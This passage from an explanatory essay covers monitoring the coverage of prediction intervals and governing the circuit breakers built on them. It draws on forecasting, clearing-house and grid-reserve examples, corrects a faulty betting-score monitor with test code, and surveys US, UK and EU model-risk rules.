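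The English forecasters had an easier task, so their results do not show that they had solved the problem the Americans faced. They forecast two weeks ahead instead of four, and admissions instead of cases. COVID-19 admissions were also nearly flat that winter, which made them easy to predict.

American forecasts of influenza admissions are a closer comparison, and they did worse. According to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained 86% of outcomes one week ahead and 78% four weeks ahead in the second season. From October 2022 to January 2023, as admissions rose quickly and then peaked, only one model had coverage above 80%. That model relied on human judgement and submitted too few forecasts to qualify for the full-season comparison. Forecasting hospital admissions instead of cases evidently helps, but it does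 not prevent coverage from falling in a sudden wave.

### Clearing houses

A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller of a financial contract and pays one side if the other defaults. It protects itself by collecting a deposit, called margin, from its members. The rules require this margin to cover at least 99% of estimated exposures, which makes it a one-sided prediction interval like a bank's VaR. Clearing houses test the margin against outcomes and publish the coverage they achieved.

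Clearing houses can check their coverage without waiting for a member to default. A clearing house can use market prices to calculate what it would have lost on every account if the member had defaulted, so it can tell within days whether each interval contained the outcome. This avoids the selection bias faced by home buyers and lenders, who see outcomes only for the homes they buy or the loans they make.

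A clearing house's published average coverage can meet its target even when many accounts fall short on the same days. Suppose a clearing house tests 200 accounts on each of 250 days a year, which gives 50,000 results. Coverage of 99% allows 500 misses. If 100 accounts fell short on each of five days and none did on the others, the clearing house would report exactly 99%, although half of the accounts had too little margin on the days when a default was most likely. Members would learn more about their risk from the number of misses on the worst day and the size of the largest shortfall.

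The clearing house can immediately demand more margin, but its members then have to find cash during a market crisis. This can force them to sell assets, just as a higher capital multiplier can force banks to sell.

### Power reserves

A grid operator has to match supply and demand continuously, so it keeps spare capacity ready in case its forecasts of demand, wind or sunshine are wrong. Some operators, including California's, use quantiles of past forecast errors to decide how much to keep, much as conformal prediction uses them to set the width of an interval.

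The operator learns within hours whether the reserve was sufficient. If a reserve is meant to cover 97.5% of hourly shortfalls, the operator can expect it to be too small in about 219 hours a year. Those hours matter far more if they all come on summer evenings, when solar output falls while demand stays high, than if they are spread over the year. The operator therefore needs to count them separately by hour and season, using groupings fixed in advance.

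A grid operator also has fewer fallbacks than the other forecasters, because it can't stop balancing the grid, whereas the CDC could take down a web page. The operator can hold a larger reserve, at a cost to customers, or call on expensive emergency capacity. A breaker for such a system can only widen the margin or bring in people, and it needs to do so before the reserve runs out.

### Zillow's home buying

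Zillow, an American property website, used automated price forecasts to help it buy homes for resale. It closed this home-buying business in 2021 after the forecasts failed. Each home took months to resell, so the company kept buying more before it knew what the earlier ones would sell for. After it stopped buying, it still had to sell the homes it owned.

The invented firm faces the same delay. But coverage can stay at its stated level while a firm overpays, so failed price forecasts are not evidence about prediction intervals. As well as coverage, a home buyer of this kind needs to track its average error on resales and the total value of its unsold homes. The value of unsold homes is available every day, long before the first resale.

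## Testing the breaker and deciding who controls it

If the breaker has never tripped, the model may be sound or the breaker may be broken, and the home-buying firm can't tell which from a dashboard that shows no alarms. Before relying on the breaker, the firm should test it on records whose true coverage is known, including some that should trip it.

### A monitor that could never raise the alarm

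In April 2026 Burning Cost printed a monitor of about 40 lines of Python for insurers who want to check the coverage of their intervals. It keeps a betting score like the one described earlier, which starts at 1 and should raise the alarm at 20. After each outcome the program calculates

new score = old score × (1 + stake × (hit − 0.90))

where "hit" is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. The stake depends on the coverage recorded so far and is zero when that is 90% or more. Suppose the first outcome is a miss:

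1. The program adds the miss to its record and estimates coverage as (0 + 0.90)/(1 + 1) = 0.45.
2. Its stake formula gives (0.90 − 0.45)/(0.10 × 0.55) ≈ 8.2, which the program cuts to its maximum of 1.1111101.
3. The score becomes 1 × (1 + 1.1111101 × (0 − 0.90)) ≈ 0.0000009.

One miss has cut the score to less than a millionth. A hit at the maximum stake raises the score by only 11%, so it would take 133 such hits to bring it back to 1. But if only hits follow, the stake falls back to zero by the ninth hit.

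The program has the sign of the bet wrong, so it wins on hits, whereas a test for low coverage has to win on misses. It also sets the stake after seeing the outcome, so a miss raises the stake just before the bet loses and a hit lowers it just before the bet wins. No sequence of outcomes can therefore lift the score above 1, let alone to 20.

The fault is easy to overlook because a working score also sits near zero after a long good record, so the broken score suggests that coverage is fine. The formula in the tutorial's text has the same wrong sign as the code, so comparing the two would not have revealed the error. The text does state that the stake must come before the outcome, so a careful reviewer could have caught the timing error. Burning Cost gives expected detection times, at 250 outcomes a month, of three to four months if coverage is 80% and eight to ten months if it is 85%. The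 printed program would never detect either. A correct score using the bets described earlier would need about ten days at 80% and one month at 85%.

The corrected update takes two lines:

```python
lam = 0.556   # the stake, fixed before the outcome is known
self.M *= 1 + lam * ((1 - z) - self.alpha)
```

Here `z` is 1 for a hit and `alpha` is the promised miss rate of 0.10. A miss now multiplies the score by 1.5 and a hit multiplies it by 0.944, as they should. For a suspected miss rate q, the best stake is (q − 0.10)/(0.10 × 0.90), which is 0.556 when q is 0.15. If the program sets the stake from past outcomes, it has to do so before adding the new outcome.

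If only the sign were corrected, the program would still set its first stake after the outcome was known. It would stake 1.11 on a miss, doubling the score, and nothing on a hit, leaving the score unchanged. With a sound model, the expected factor would be 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1, which is above 1, so the limit on false alarms would no longer hold.

Two lines would have exposed the original error, once Python's `random` module is available:

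```python
monitor = CoverageMonitor()
print(any(monitor.update(random.random() < 0.70)["flagged"] for _ in range(5000)))
```

The test feeds the monitor up to 5,000 outcomes with 70% coverage and prints whether it raised the alarm. It prints `False` for the original monitor and `True` for the corrected one, which typically raises the alarm after about 40 outcomes. The firm can also check the corrected monitor without random numbers by feeding it eight misses in a row, which must trip it because 1.5⁸ is 25.6, above the alarm threshold.

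### Simulating sound and failing intervals

A test for false alarms alone would have given the faulty monitor a perfect result, since it never raises any. The firm has to simulate both kinds of record, and it should run them through the program that will run live, because a tidy copy in an analyst's notebook may not contain the same mistakes. For the simple score with a threshold of 20, the results should look roughly like this:

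| Simulated record | Expected result |
|---|---|
| 10% misses, independent | Alarm in about 4% of runs |
| 15% misses | Alarm after about 245 sales on average |
| 20% misses | Alarm after about 85 sales |
| 30% misses | Alarm after about 40 sales |
| 10% misses, with a correlation of 0.05 within each week | Alarm in roughly a quarter of runs |

Each sound run should last as long as the firm expects to use the monitor, say five years or 10,400 sales. A monitor with a 4% false-alarm rate should raise about 40 false alarms in 1,000 such runs, give or take a dozen. More than about 64 would suggest that the true rate is above the 5% limit. Zero would be just as suspicious, because a monitor with a 4% rate would almost never raise none.

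The last row shows why the simulation must include the awkward features of real data, such as correlated misses. To create these, the firm can draw a new miss probability each week from a beta distribution with parameters 1.9 and 17.1 and apply it to each of the week's 40 sales. The average miss rate is still 10%, and the weekly bet described earlier should stay within its limit on these data unless the code is wrong.

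### Late, missing and duplicated outcomes

Next, the firm can corrupt the simulated records in the ways a real data feed might. It should first hold back every outcome for nine weeks and check that the program still matches each sale to the interval issued at the time.

Missing data are harder to detect because they can hide misses, just as unsold homes do. If true coverage is 80% but staff set aside half of the misses to check their surprising prices, recorded coverage is 80/90, or 89%. The score then tends to fall, and the alarm may never go off. The firm needs to compare its number of recorded outcomes with an independent count of sales, such as a land registry's, because a lower threshold wouldn't fix this.

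Duplicates cause the opposite error. If the feed delivers every sale twice, the monitor squares every factor, and the score reaches 20 when it should be about 4.5. The limit on the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to 22%.

If the feed stops, the score stays where it is, so the firm needs a separate alarm for missing data. With an average of 40 independent sales a week, it would see 20 or fewer by chance less than once in 1,000 weeks, so a count that low could trigger the alarm. Until somebody finds the cause, the dashboard should show coverage as unknown, and the firm should use the fallback it chose for that case.

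### Replaying past crises

A simulation contains only the failures that its author thought of, so the firm should also test the monitor on data from a real downturn. To do this, it replays the old sales in date order and gives the monitor only the data available on each day. The intervals come from a model fitted only to earlier sales, and the monitor receives each price as first recorded, on the day it arrived.

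The firm should measure the result in money as well as weeks. If the intervals fail as in the previous cost example, the firm loses $440,000 a week. If the breaker trips in week ten, when the first week of outcomes arrives, the firm will already have made about 200 bad purchases and lost $4.4 million. By week 14 the loss is about $6.2 million, so a better test could save up to $1.8 million. To reduce the first $4.4 million, the firm needs lower purchase limits or quick appraisals.

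The firm can set the breaker's thresholds on one housing downturn and test them on another, ideally in a different region. Downturns are rare, so the firm could easily end up adjusting the thresholds until the breaker trips in time in the best-known one, and success in that downturn would then be no evidence that the breaker works. The firm should also replay the quiet years, counting a cost of $67,000 for each week of needless review. A replay can't show how competitors would have reacted if the firm had stopped buying.

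### Rehearsing the fallback

Even if the monitor works, the breaker may fail to stop the offers. The only convincing test is to trip it on purpose on an ordinary day, preferably without warning the buyers. The firm makes 14 automatic offers a day, so if its offer software reads the breaker's status only overnight, up to 14 more will go out after the trip. The test also shows whether there are people available to review the cases, whether they can open them, and what happens to offers that owners have received but not yet accepted. A day of full review costs the firm about $13,000 when its intervals are sound, which is small compared with the cost of a week of bad purchases.

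The firm should also test what happens when the monitor itself is switched off. If the offer software can't read the breaker's status, it should behave as though the breaker had tripped.

### Who holds the switch

Suppose the head of purchasing earns a bonus of 5% of each week's profit and pays nothing back after a loss. If the intervals are sound, the bonus is $8,000 with automatic offers and $4,650 with every offer sent to review. If the intervals have failed, there is no bonus either way. The head of purchasing therefore does better by continuing with automatic offers, however likely a failure is. At a 50% chance of failure, the firm would expect to lose $140,000 a week by continuing and make $13,000 with review.

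The team that profits from automation shouldn't have sole control of the breaker, mainly because there is nearly always a respectable argument for waiting another week before stopping. Even honest people will find that argument more persuasive than others do if their pay depends on automation. A risk team has the opposite bias if its managers blame it for losses but never for missed profits, so it shouldn't set the thresholds alone either.

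A sensible arrangement is for the people responsible for the firm's total losses, such as a risk committee, to approve the permitted false-alarm rate and the cost estimates. Analysts then calculate the thresholds from these. Purchasing can supply the profit figures but can't approve the result. Anyone in either team should be able to stop the offers, but overriding an alarm should take two people, at least one from outside purchasing.

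Some overrides will be right, for example when a data supplier has sent every sale record twice. But each override should expire after a fixed time, perhaps a week, and lower the purchase limit. The log should contain the score, the threshold, the names, the reason and the evidence available at the time. The monitor keeps counting during the override. When the homes bought under it sell, the firm adds their coverage to the log entry, and after several overrides it can see whether the reasons were good.

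### Spotting thresholds that someone has loosened

The firm can also weaken the breaker without formally overriding an alarm, by raising the threshold in steps that might each look reasonable. Suppose the threshold starts at 15 misses in 100 sales, and the firm raises it to 18 after one alarm and to 20 after the next. The chance of catching a fall to 80% coverage drops from 92% to 73% and then to 54%.

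An auditor can check whether threshold changes tend to follow alarms. If the firm had three alarms in a year, the two-week periods after them cover six of the 52 weeks. If three threshold changes were made at random times that year, the chance of all three falling within those six weeks would be about 1 in 650. A stronger check is to rerun the monitor on the year's outcomes with the original thresholds and list the alarms that the changes prevented.

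A team can also get the same result less visibly. If it resets the betting score whenever the score reaches 10, the alarm at 20 will never go off, because a single miss multiplies the score by only 1.5. Burning Cost recommends a reset after each recalibration, which is reasonable, but a team could recalibrate whenever the score nears 20. It could also reclassify misses as data errors or move homes with many misses into another segment. The auditor should therefore track resets, corrections and segment changes as well as the thresholds.

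The firm may still have good reason to raise a threshold, for instance if it finds that misses are more correlated than it assumed. It should then repeat the simulations, publish the new detection rates internally and apply the change only after it has dealt with the current alarm.

### US guidance on model risk

Outside the capital rules for trading models, regulators leave nearly all of this to the firm. The main American text was SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk, until 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the two other federal bank regulators, replaced it on that date. The three agencies also withdrew some narrower documents, including a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

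The new text is relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It calls for "outcomes analysis", which means comparing a model's outputs with what happened. If errors persist beyond the bank's own performance thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The guidance doesn't mention interval coverage, set a threshold or require a bank to stop using a model.

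It does support the separation of powers described above. Banks should identify conflicts of interest, such as those between a model's developers and its validators. Reviewers need expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made.

The guidance is not enforceable, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. KPMG points out that supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other machine-learning models. In April the regulators planned to ask for information on AI models, including the excluded kinds.

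### The British principles

The British equivalent is the PRA's *SS1/23* (2023), in force since 17 May 2024. It applies to banks permitted to calculate capital with their own models, and covers every model that informs their business decisions, including ones they buy.

A draft from the PRA (2022) comes closer to describing a breaker than anything in the American text. Under the draft, banks should decide how far a model's performance may deviate from expectations and define the triggers in advance. Once a model crosses them, the bank should apply controls such as an alternative model, closer review or more frequent monitoring, and have a process for escalating the problem. The bank chooses the measure and the limit, so it could satisfy this passage without counting how often outcomes fall outside the prediction intervals.

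British officials have so far shown little interest in more detailed rules. In April 2026, Breeden and Woods, two deputy governors of the Bank of England, told the finance minister that most participants in the Bank's discussions with firms saw no need yet for detailed rules specific to AI. In a separate summary of such discussions, the Bank of England (2026) reports that several firms doubted that having a person in the loop would be enough as AI agents spread, and wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank and at the Financial Stability Board, an international body, have also suggested that overall accountability matters more than having a person in the loop.

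The firms have a point about coverage. A reviewer who approves 70 offers a week sees them one at a time, long before the homes sell, so they cannot notice that the miss rate has risen from 10% to 15%.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its strictest duties cover only "high-risk" systems. Among financial uses, these include systems that assess people's creditworthiness (except to detect fraud) or price their life and health insurance, as McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains. Valuing homes isn't on that list, so these duties probably wouldn't apply to the invented firm, though they would apply to a lender that scores borrowers.

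In July 2026 the European Union postponed many of the duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The present dates are:

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Provider, which develops the system | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Monitoring, logs and suspension (Article 26) | Deployer, which uses the system | The same two dates |
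| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Provider | 2 August 2026 |

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a system must be able to detect unexpected performance, override its outputs and halt it safely with a stop button or similar control. They must also stay aware that people tend to trust machines too readily. A provider could comply by supplying a stop button, even if no alarm ever prompts anyone to use it.

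The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system according to its instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority. Deployers who have reason to think the system presents a risk must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. "Risk" means a danger to health, safety or fundamental rights, so a drop in coverage that only costs the deployer money would not trigger this duty. Financial firms can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial law.

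Deployers must also keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Six months would be enough for most of the home-buying firm's sales, but a lender that deleted its logs then could never check its intervals against loans that take one to three years to resolve.

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's life. The 2026 amendment did not change its start date, but it postponed the sections that define high-risk systems and set the requirements providers must check, so the duty probably has little practical effect before December 2027. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plan. None of the three articles mentions stated or realised coverage, so the Commission could use the template to ask for both wherever a system issues intervals.

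Older systems may stay outside these rules for much longer. If a provider puts a credit-scoring system on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Cooley notes that later copies of the same model share the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.
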